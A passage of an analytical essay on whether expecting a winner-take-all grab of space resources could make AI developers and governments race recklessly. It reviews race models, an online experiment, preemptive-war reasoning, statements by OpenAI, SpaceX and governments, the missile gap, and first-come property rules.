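When e = 1, raising the prize from 10 to 1,000 adds only 5 percentage points to the risk. When the prize is 10, raising e from 0.6 to 1 adds 37 points. If someone already thinks winning on Earth is worth far more than everything a disaster would destroy, adding galaxies to the prize gives them little reason to become more reckless. But they might become much more reckless if they concluded that a loser could never recover, which MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would be the result of a space grab.

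The size of the prize matters more to a government that thinks a disaster would be at least as bad as victory would be good. It takes no risk when V = 1, but would take some if it valued the resources of space enough. The right-hand column shows, however, that no prize is large enough to make either racer accept any danger when k = 1 and losing safely is at least half as good as winning safely. The same is true when e = 1 and k is 0.5 or less, meaning that carelessness adds little speed.

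### Whether a worse disaster would slow the race

In the example, a larger D makes both racers more careful. But Tan (2026) concluded in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a disaster makes no difference once a race is under way.

Tan's model has two players, each of which can deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both players lose D. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both, so a player prefers leading to following once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D.

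Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. Both sides want to deploy first once the AI is worth more than 1.25, but the leader's expected payoff from deploying is negative unless the AI is worth at least 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, both still want to deploy first above 1.25, but the break-even value rises to 251.25.

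A larger prize makes these racers deploy earlier. If the deployment cost is 1 and the follower gets nothing, leading is better than following as soon as πV reaches 1. The AI needs a 10% chance of being safe to reach that point if V is 10, but only a 0.1% chance if V is 1,000. Tan assumes that safety improves with the time spent on research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing shortens that time.

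In the model, the case for a trusted leader can also make a race worse. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, a disaster costing 100 gives it an extra reason worth 10 to deploy first. That is ten times the cost of deployment in the example, so the player would rush even with no prize. If both players think their own AI is safer, their fear of disaster speeds up the race.

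*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the prospect of a terrible enough disaster could make both sides pause. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win, but its chance is lower if its rival races. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster costs both states C. The winner's advantage has almost the same role as enmity, except that this model allows a disaster to be much worse than losing to a rival.

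Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states. The second column describes how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. Below the first, both race.

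Roussel and colleagues measure C, the harm from a disaster, relative to the value of a safe win, so a more valuable prize lowers it. Suppose a government thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning on Earth would be good, so C is 10. With W = 1 and low uncertainty, it should pause whatever its rival does. If it then decides that the resources of space make winning ten times as valuable, C falls to 1, and it should race even if its rival pauses. This is the clearest way that expecting the winner to take everything could turn a cautious government into a reckless one, though only if the government values those resources that highly.

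A large lead does not always prevent a race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. The leader should pause even if the other state races. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and that gain is worth the danger to it.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because their models make different assumptions about what one side can achieve by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally unsafe AI instead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses removes the danger if it still wins. When the states are equal and uncertainty is low, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough,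 even that small reduction is worth losing most of the chance of victory.

Tan's assumption fits the last stage of a close race, when a rival is about to deploy, but fits poorly if a pause gives both sides time to make their AI safer or if the rival was hurrying mainly because it expected the other side to hurry. Tan acknowledges that an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable. Tan's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, and neither shows how often real governments face each situation.

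### How much danger the contest adds

These models show when racers take risks, but not how much of the danger comes from wanting to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of wanting to win from that of each company counting only its own share of the harm it might do.

In Gan's model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and everything else the companies own. Gan assumes that companies racing at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. The last two figures come from a scenario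 by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. If a rule held all three companies to the common pace that maximised their total expected payoff, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6%.

Gan also varied the size of the prize while keeping the effect of a head start the same. Here "stake" means what each company would have after a safe race, whether or not it won.

| Prize compared with one company's stake | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
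|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times | 95% | 81% |

The first tripling of the prize adds 26 percentage points to the risk and the second adds 6, partly because the companies have by then reached the model's limit on research. The added risk from a still larger prize would be hard to see. With the prize at three times the stake, doubling the effect of a head start also pushes companies to this limit. Under the common rule, the risk stays at about 6% in all three rows, because one of the companies gets the prize however fast they go.

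If speed no longer helped a company win, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, so the contest would account for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the harm it might cause, the contest would account for only 39%. The contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them. Gan averages the two figures to get 65%. The average is 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

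These numbers are not evidence that real companies are racing for a prize, because Gan chose the importance of a head start so that the model would produce the assumed amount of research. The other motives in the model were too weak to produce that much, so Gan had to attribute a large part of it to the contest. In the model, companies also lose only their own stakes in the catastrophe, so they are more willing to gamble than people who care about everyone else's lives would be.

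The model gives some reason to doubt that one careful company could make the race safe. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. But if all three published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common pace without a rule. Gan also describes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. This contrasts with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that ignorance is safest, probably because firms in the newer model can respond to each other during the race.

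### Sharing the winnings

Losing a race is less bad if the winner shares the prize. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such clauses in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added one to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*.

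Under the clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. The companies may value the donation less than their own profits, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, which is 0 if they value the two equally and 1 if they think the donation is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies both the winner's and the loser's payoffs by 1 − τd, which, as before, changes nobody's behaviour. But it also multiplies the enmity between the companies by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which makes them safer.

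Suppose a company leads by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, so its AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the companies agree to donate half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 90%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 (a 50% chance of a prize worth 1) to 0.81 (a 90% chance of a prize it values at 0.9).

Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to join the clause when the race is more dangerous. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to join, since the clause only takes away part of its prize. This is another reason to negotiate before anyone is far ahead, besides those from comparing a sure share with a gamble.

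Tan also recommends sharing but finds that much more is needed. In the earlier example with a disaster costing 100, the follower must receive nearly 49% of the prize before the players wait as long as is best for them jointly. The difference again comes from whether one side can reduce the danger on its own. A company in the model that Bova and colleagues use can choose to be safer, so fear of disaster helps to restrain it. Tan's racers can't reduce the danger by waiting, so only the cost of deployment and the follower's share restrain them.

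All of these results assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to leave an agreement after learning who was ahead, because the agreement would still make the rest of the race safer for them. That reason no longer applies once the race is over. The researchers acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

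### What players did in an experimental race

Experiments can test whether people take risks as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied.

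The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner or tied player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the game. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 27 units on average with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. If both always chose Safe, they would each get 59. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

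The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. For a player at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if only the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round than if both had chosen Safe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

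The evidence for this second effect is thin. The effect was statistically significant in the full analysis that accounted for players' first moves (p = 0.048), but not in the one that left them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead, so the effects of position and earlier choices are hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against treating these results as proof of causation, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence.

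The reported effect of the 10% maximum is also inconsistent. According to a caption, the group with this maximum chose Unsafe less often than the others, but the signs of the test statistics and regression estimates imply that it did so more often. The second version makes more sense because these players had less to lose.

The experiment can't show whether a larger prize makes people more reckless, because the prize was always 100 units. A player's risk-taking could ruin only that player, but an unsafe AI might ruin the opponent too. The players were individuals in a short online game, whereas governments have advisers, budgets and years to decide. The imitation effect is plausible outside the laboratory because people behave similarly in many other repeated games, but its size here is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a rival's AI programme. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier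 experiments in which people often took greater risks as contests became closer to winner-take-all. Those results fit the models' emphasis on the gap between winner and loser better than this experiment does, although they didn't involve technology that could harm everyone.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

A country that might lose the race can also respond by attacking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both could do better by agreeing on the likely result in advance. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a country that expects to become weaker may attack because it can't trust its rival to keep its promises later.

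Suppose two countries, A and B, want to divide resources worth 100. They can divide 5 now and the other 95 only later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would be better off if A got 60 and B got 40 without a war.

But B is about to gain much better AI or an industry in space, after which A's chance of winning will fall to 10%. B could then expect 0.9 × 95 − 10 = 75.5 from a war over the remaining resources. It would fight rather than accept less, so it would give A at most 19.5. Even if B also handed over all 5 available today, A would get only 24.5, less than half of what it expects from attacking now. B may sincerely promise A 60, but A has no reason to believe that B will keep that promise once B is stronger.

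A smaller loss of power would also be enough. The table shows how far A's later chance of winning would have to fall from 60% before no believable promise could prevent an attack. It assumes that both countries have linear preferences and can still divide only 5 today.

| Total resources | Cost of war to each side | A attacks if its later chance of winning would be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 37% |
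| 100 | 30 | A never attacks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 54% |

A larger prize makes war more likely here because the losses from war don't grow with the prize, and because almost all of the prize lies in the future, so B can't hand it over in advance. With a prize of 1,000, even a slight expected decline is enough to lead to war. For a government with ordinary diminishing returns, however, ten times the resources would be worth much less than ten times as much, and a nuclear war could destroy nearly everything it values. In the late 1940s, the United States expected to lose its nuclear monopoly, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

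A has less reason to strike if its decline is temporary. Suppose A would be weak only while the countries divided the next 5 of the 95, and would then regain its 60% chance of winning a war over the last 90. A could expect 54 − 10 = 44 from fighting at that point, and B would concede up to 64 to avoid a war. Including the 5 available today, B could offer A more than 50 in total and still have reason to keep its word. But if B used its temporary lead to seize the Solar System permanently, that later bargain would never happen. A country that expects this has a reason to strike even if it is confident it could otherwise catch up on Earth.

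Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI makes such judgements unusually difficult. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily count AI capabilities or predict their effects in a war. Two countries might each believe they would win. A country might also fear that a rival's AI will soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers or intercept its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

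Fearon himself doubted in 2025 that AI would make this possible, since countries could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others quoted by Rendall and colleagues think spies would soon copy any advantage. If they are right, the permanent shift in power that makes an early attack attractive would not happen. But a government has to decide before it knows whether they are right, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make it quicker to attack in a crisis.

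## Whether the people who run AI programmes hold this expectation

Race models show how an actor would behave if it expected the loser to get nothing, but not whether anyone who runs an AI programme expects this. The evidence for that comes from speeches, company filings, press reports and spending, and is easy to overinterpret. An executive who talks about settling the galaxy clearly thinks the stakes are enormous, but may also think there will be room for everyone. Someone who believes that the first to arrive will keep everything might still make the same decisions as someone who doesn't. To show that the belief drives a race, we would need to find a decision that it changed, and outsiders rarely learn why executives and ministers decide as they do.

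### OpenAI and the single winner

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it capped what investors could earn, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond the cap. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) puts the cap at 100 times the investment. Few companies return that much, but OpenAI said at the time that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

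In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace this arrangement with ordinary shares. Altman, its chief executive, told employees in a letter that the cap had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world of many great AGI companies (OpenAI, 2025).

If Altman's account is right, the possibility of a single winner influenced the legal form of OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies. But OpenAI had in mind a company earning a vast share of the world's income, and the letter doesn't mention space. OpenAI also responded by promising to share the winnings, much as a company would under a windfall clause, rather than by racing harder.

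The fear of a single winner on Earth had already helped to create OpenAI and affected its decisions. Musk's lawsuit against the company made public a September 2017 email in which two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one, but Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk was asking for enough control to become a dictator himself. The same fear led OpenAI to promise in its 2018 charter that it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead.

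Altman's explanation for dropping the cap is open to some doubt. If many companies were going to share the profits, few investors would ever reach the cap, so they would gain little from its removal. But an investor could make a hundredfold return without OpenAI becoming a monopoly. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in early 2025, so anyone who had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would already have reached the limit, ignoring later share sales. The Economist had also reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would take it to about 620 times the investment within ten years. Altman wrote in his letter that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, which could explain the change even if his view of who would win had stayed the same.

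OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and owned shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of OpenAI at its $500 billion valuation at the time. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone.

This probably leaves the nonprofit better off if there are many AGI companies. It leaves the nonprofit much worse off if OpenAI wins outright, because the nonprofit would have received nearly everything above the caps and will now receive about a quarter. It also gives investors a share of anything OpenAI comes to own in space. Previously, an investor who had reached the cap would have gained nothing more if OpenAI had gone on to own the asteroid belt.

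Altman's reported remarks about space are much grander than anything in the letter. Amir Efrati wrote in The Information's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the 'Light Cone'* that Altman had discussed colonising the light cone, the whole region that light leaving Earth could ever reach. Efrati's source was one unnamed person who had heard Altman speak. Altman also speculated publicly in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, that humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonisation the next.

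Neither remark implies that one company would own the places people settled. Efrati's article appeared within days of the letter about many great AGI companies, so Altman seems to have had ambitions beyond Earth while expecting plenty of competition.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Altman had explored raising money for a controlling stake in Stoke Space, a rocket company, partly with the aim of putting data centres in orbit. The talks ended without a deal. He might have pursued them harder if he expected the first company in space to take everything, though he could also have had trouble finding the money.

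In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) set out three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. None concerns space. They oppose concentrating power in a few companies or governments, and want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this publicly, whatever its leaders believe. Altman and Pachocki also admit that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, which gives OpenAI a reason to hurry even if nobody there expects the first actor in space to take everything.

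### Musk, SpaceX and computing in orbit

Musk has more power to act on such an expectation. SpaceX launches most of the world's payload mass. In February 2026 it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, including its data centres and Grok models. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public.

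In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that it hopes to make life multiplanetary and eventually help humanity reach "Kardashev Type II", the level on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale at which a civilisation uses all the energy of its star. That would take something like a complete Dyson swarm. In January SpaceX had asked to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC (2026), the American regulator that licenses satellites, quoted the company's description of them as a "first step" towards Type II.

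SpaceX, the world's largest launch company and a developer of frontier AI, says its long-term aim is to harness the Sun's entire energy output. This statement carries weight because it appears in documents for which securities law holds the company responsible. But SpaceX's case for starting now is mostly about electricity. It argues that data centres need more power than grids on Earth can add, and that a solar array in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as one on the ground. Cheaper energy would lower the cost of running AI, and SpaceX believes that companies which combine models and computing well are "best positioned to win the AI race".

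On this account, SpaceX is going into space to do better in AI. The winner-take-all argument predicts the reverse, that people will race in AI because they want space. Musk has also suggested a link in that direction, with AI as a source of money for expansion. In his statement on the xAI merger, quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that data centres in space would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon".

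Musk may have thought about AI this way for years. OpenAI has said that in 2017, when Musk wanted a majority of its shares, he mentioned needing $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published this, so it had a reason to select that remark. If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence that someone wanted more control over an AI company because of an ambition in space.

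However, the ambition doesn't seem to depend on excluding anyone. In its filing, SpaceX presents settlement largely as a way to keep humans from sharing "the same fate as dinosaurs". A city on Mars would protect humanity from the loss of Earth even if other people had settled there first.

SpaceX's plans for the next few years are also tiny compared with the Sun's output. It wants to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year, which would mean launching about a million metric tons. At 100 tons per Starship, that is 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in its history. Yet 100 gigawatts is only about 0.5% of the energy humanity uses now. Industry in space would have to double about 42 times from that level to reach a thousandth of the Sun's output. Satellites made on Earth could never do that, so self-growing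 bases matter much more to the winner-take-all argument than data centres in orbit.

The company's estimates of its markets and its actual spending give a better idea of its priorities.

| Part of the business | SpaceX's estimate of the available market | Capital spending, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $1.6 trillion | $1.3 billion |
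| AI | $26.5 trillion | $7.7 billion |

Space is only 1.3% of the total market, although the estimate leaves out industries that don't exist yet, such as asteroid mining. AI accounts for 76% of the capital spending, and most of that money has gone into equipment on Earth. SpaceWar pointed out that the orbital data centres did not yet appear among the company's assets. However, SpaceX counts Starship research separately, and spent another $930 million on it in the same three months.

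SpaceX has also agreed to rent about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. A company that thought the first to reach AGI would take everything should be very reluctant to rent a rival the chips to get there. SpaceX would no doubt answer that it has enough capacity for its own models and can end the deal at 90 days' notice after the first three months. Even so, the contract is more informative than the language about stars, because SpaceX would have a great deal to lose by signing it if its leaders expected a single winner soon.

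Musk's pay gives him a personal reason to settle space. In January SpaceX's board granted him a billion shares, which he will receive in full only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) valued the shares at $165 billion in June. The Edge Singapore described another award, of 302.1 million shares, that depends partly on data centres away from Earth delivering 100 terawatts of computing a year, about five times the rate at which humanity now uses energy.

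These awards reward expansion, but neither target requires SpaceX to be first. Musk would get the same shares for settling a million people on Mars even if China had already settled two million there. He would also need to live long enough. Dan Walter, a pay consultant quoted by The Edge Singapore, called goals of this kind "an aspiration". Under American accounting rules, a company records the cost of such an award once it judges the target probable. SpaceX had not recorded any expense for either award, so it apparently didn't think a million people on Mars was likely.

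Some of the grand language may be aimed at investors. *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition*, by the research firm Forrester, notes that the application for a million satellites coincided with news of the xAI merger and a possible share sale. SpaceX warns in its filing that many of its plans depend on technologies that do not exist and may never be profitable.

SpaceX calls itself the only company capable of building AI computing in orbit at scale, and writes that control of chips, data centres and power will determine the future of AI. These are claims of lasting commercial advantage, which companies often make when they sell shares, and they are much weaker than a claim that latecomers will be shut out of the Solar System. Several other companies evidently think they can still compete, since GeekWire lists Starcloud, Sophia Space and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin among those pursuing data centres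 in orbit.

### Other laboratories

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in June 2025 that if AI went well, people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, starting in 2030. That claim is as ambitious as any of Musk's. He was describing what a flourishing humanity would do with abundant energy and better science. Google also plans to test AI chips on two satellites by early 2027 under Project Suncatcher, which it announced in November 2025. Its main reason is again solar power.

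Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he avoids the subject because people who discuss radical AI futures often adopt a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes others take them less seriously. He also argued that democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. His argument is a version of the trusted-leader view and concerns power on Earth.

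Amodei's remark is a reason not to rely too heavily on what executives leave out. Someone who believed that the first actor would take the Solar System would have good reasons to keep quiet, since the claim sounds eccentric and could alarm regulators. The public record therefore can't rule out the expectation. But the reasons executives do give, including profit, scientific progress and fear of a less careful rival, are strong enough to explain the race we see without an additional prize in space.

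### What governments say they are racing for

Governments have said much more openly than companies that they want to win. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It mentioned space only as a precedent, saying that America had to win this race as it had won the space race. The prize in that comparison is prestige and leadership, as Apollo did not give anyone ownership of the Moon.

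China's State Council gave similar reasons in its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, an engine of economic growth and a matter of national security, and aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A few weeks later, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. This was a winner-take-all claim, but it was about the world rather than space, and Russia has never been close to leading in AI.

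Officials who run space programmes have come closer to stating this expectation. Ye Peijian, a senior figure in China's lunar programme, compared the Moon and Mars to islands that China disputes with its neighbours. He said that if others got there first, they would take over, and China would be unable to go even if it wanted to. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, ordered the agency to speed up its plans for a nuclear reactor on the Moon. One reason he gave was that the first country to put a reactor there could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper American plans.

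A belief about arriving first did help shape Duffy's order, but he feared losing access to only part of the Moon, and he accelerated a reactor rather than AI. An official who thinks this way about the Moon might think the same about asteroids once AI made it possible to mine them on a large scale. For now, the people who worry about arriving first in space mostly run space agencies, while those who decide how fast to build AI talk about the economy and the military balance.

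Classified plans could differ from public ones, and a defence ministry might have secretly worked through the consequences of an industrial explosion. But AI and space programmes need large budgets, which governments usually have to justify to legislatures and allies. If fear of losing the Solar System were already a major motive for AI policy, it would be surprising to find so little sign of it in public documents that discuss rivalry with China at length.

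### The missile gap

A government might speed up its AI programme because it fears that a rival expects the first actor in space to take everything. It could easily be wrong about what the rival expects. The United States made a similar mistake between 1957 and 1961, when it overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after American spy satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, at most a twentieth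 of the number forecast.

By then the mistake had affected policy on both sides. President Eisenhower had sped up several missile programmes after Sputnik and offered medium-range missiles to European allies. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The United States had 1,000 Minutemen by 1967. Khrushchev was far behind by 1962, and he sent missiles to Cuba that year partly to make up the difference.

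Belief in the missile gap was one of several causes of the build-up. The air force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and many politicians wanted missile contracts to bring jobs to their states. Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes, doubted that the gap existed and resisted larger increases. But the belief made it much easier to argue for missiles, and the programmes continued after the evidence for the gap had collapsed.

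Company filings may be a modern counterpart to Khrushchev's boasts. Investors can discount talk of a million satellites and a Kardashev Type II civilisation as salesmanship, but a Chinese military planner may not feel able to, especially since SpaceX launches satellites for the American armed forces. China's main state-owned space contractor announced plans for gigawatt-scale computing in orbit in January 2026, days before SpaceX merged with xAI. The timing shows only that both countries are interested, but each can now cite the other's plans to justify its own.

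A mistake about space ambitions may also be harder to correct. Satellite photographs could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had, because launchers are large and stay in one place. But they can't show whether Chinese or American leaders expect the first mover to take the Solar System, since a rocket factory would look the same either way.

### Whether publicity could make the expectation come true

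If few decision-makers hold the expectation now, people who write about it might create the race they fear. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this problem for AI generally in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race can do harm before anyone is racing, because it makes rivals insecure, encourages them to cut corners and hinders cooperation. They wanted people to describe AI, where possible, as a shared project with shared benefits.

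Their warning applies more strongly to space, because a government with the winner-take-all expectation believes both that it has a rival and that losing would be permanent. A race also needs very few believers to start. Suppose five governments and companies matter, and each has an independent 5% chance of coming to hold the expectation. The chance that at least one does is 23%. If publicity doubles each actor's chance to 10%, that chance rises to 41%. The others may then have to respond to that actor whether or not they share its belief.

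Stone kept the Dyson swarm calculations private partly to limit this danger, and the post on the three-stage model also leaves out step-by-step instructions for using a swarm to take power. But the post still includes the most provocative claim, that a small head start could bring control of the Sun's energy. A minister would be much more likely to remember that claim than a table of construction times. One reader repeated it in a comment as a reason to take space settlement more seriously.

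Keeping calculations secret has another drawback, because calculations can also reassure people. Moorhouse's own debris estimates reassured him, and the low cost of a soft lock-out might reassure a government that had heard only that the first actor in space takes everything. Researchers who published the general idea but kept the numbers private could spread the fear while withholding some of the best evidence against it.

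MacAskill and Moorhouse think specialists need to hear about the issue early, because lawyers and diplomats take years to write rules and an intelligence explosion might leave them only months. If experts in space law don't know that large-scale mining and solar power in space could arrive soon, they will have no proposals ready when governments want them. MacAskill and Moorhouse can also point out that silence wouldn't keep the idea secret, since SpaceX has already told investors about it in a prospectus and any government with capable AI could ask it what to do about space.

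Their proposal is less risky than general publicity because it would reach a few hundred space lawyers. They can work on who may use an asteroid without first persuading a president that whoever gets there first will own the future. Agreement may even be easier while ministers are uninterested, since a government that considers asteroids worthless won't demand much for giving up a claim to them. But ministers who signed without caring might abandon the rules once they learned what the asteroids were worth, so they would eventually need to hear the whole argument.

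How people tell the leaders of AI programmes about the resources in space would matter. "China could take the Solar System" and "no country could safely take the Solar System, and every country would lose by trying" both draw attention to the same resources, but the first could encourage a minister to start a programme and the second to start a negotiation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice is compatible with early warning if those who give the warning also explain how uncertain the first-mover advantage is. That would be easier now, while these leaders still give other reasons for racing, than after one of them had adopted the advantage in space as a reason.

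## Agreements that could remove the reward for being first

If the leaders of AI programmes came to see space as a reason to race, the strength of their incentive would depend largely on how property in space was divided. A rule that gives property to whoever arrives first rewards speed, and economists have long argued that it leads people to arrive too early.

### Why a first-come rule is wasteful

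Suppose two equal claimants are chasing a prize worth 100. An even chance of winning is worth 50, so each will spend up to 50 on speed rather than drop out. If both spend that much, they spend 100 in total, which is all the prize is worth. If they had agreed beforehand to split the prize, each would have gained 50 and spent nothing on speed.

Waste can also come from bad timing. In *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), the economist Yoram Barzel showed that competition can make firms introduce inventions too soon, because a firm that waits for the best moment loses the invention to a less patient rival. David Haddock's *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986) applied this reasoning to first-come rules in general. For example, suppose an asteroid mine costs 100 to set up, its yearly income grows by 3% a year, and investors want a 5% return.

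- A mine with a yearly income of Y is worth Y/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50Y.
- A sole owner would wait until Y reached 5, because until then a year's delay saves more on the investment (5% of 100) than it loses in income.
- Under a first-come rule, someone opens the mine as soon as it breaks even, when 50Y = 100 and Y is only 2.
- Income takes about 31 years to grow from 2 to 5, so the race opens the mine 31 years early. A sole owner's right to wait would have been worth about 33 at that point, and the race reduces this to nothing.

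Terry Anderson and Peter Hill found the same pattern in the American West in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990). Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get 160 acres mainly by living on the land and farming it for five years. Many went before the land could support a farm because someone else would have claimed it if they had waited.

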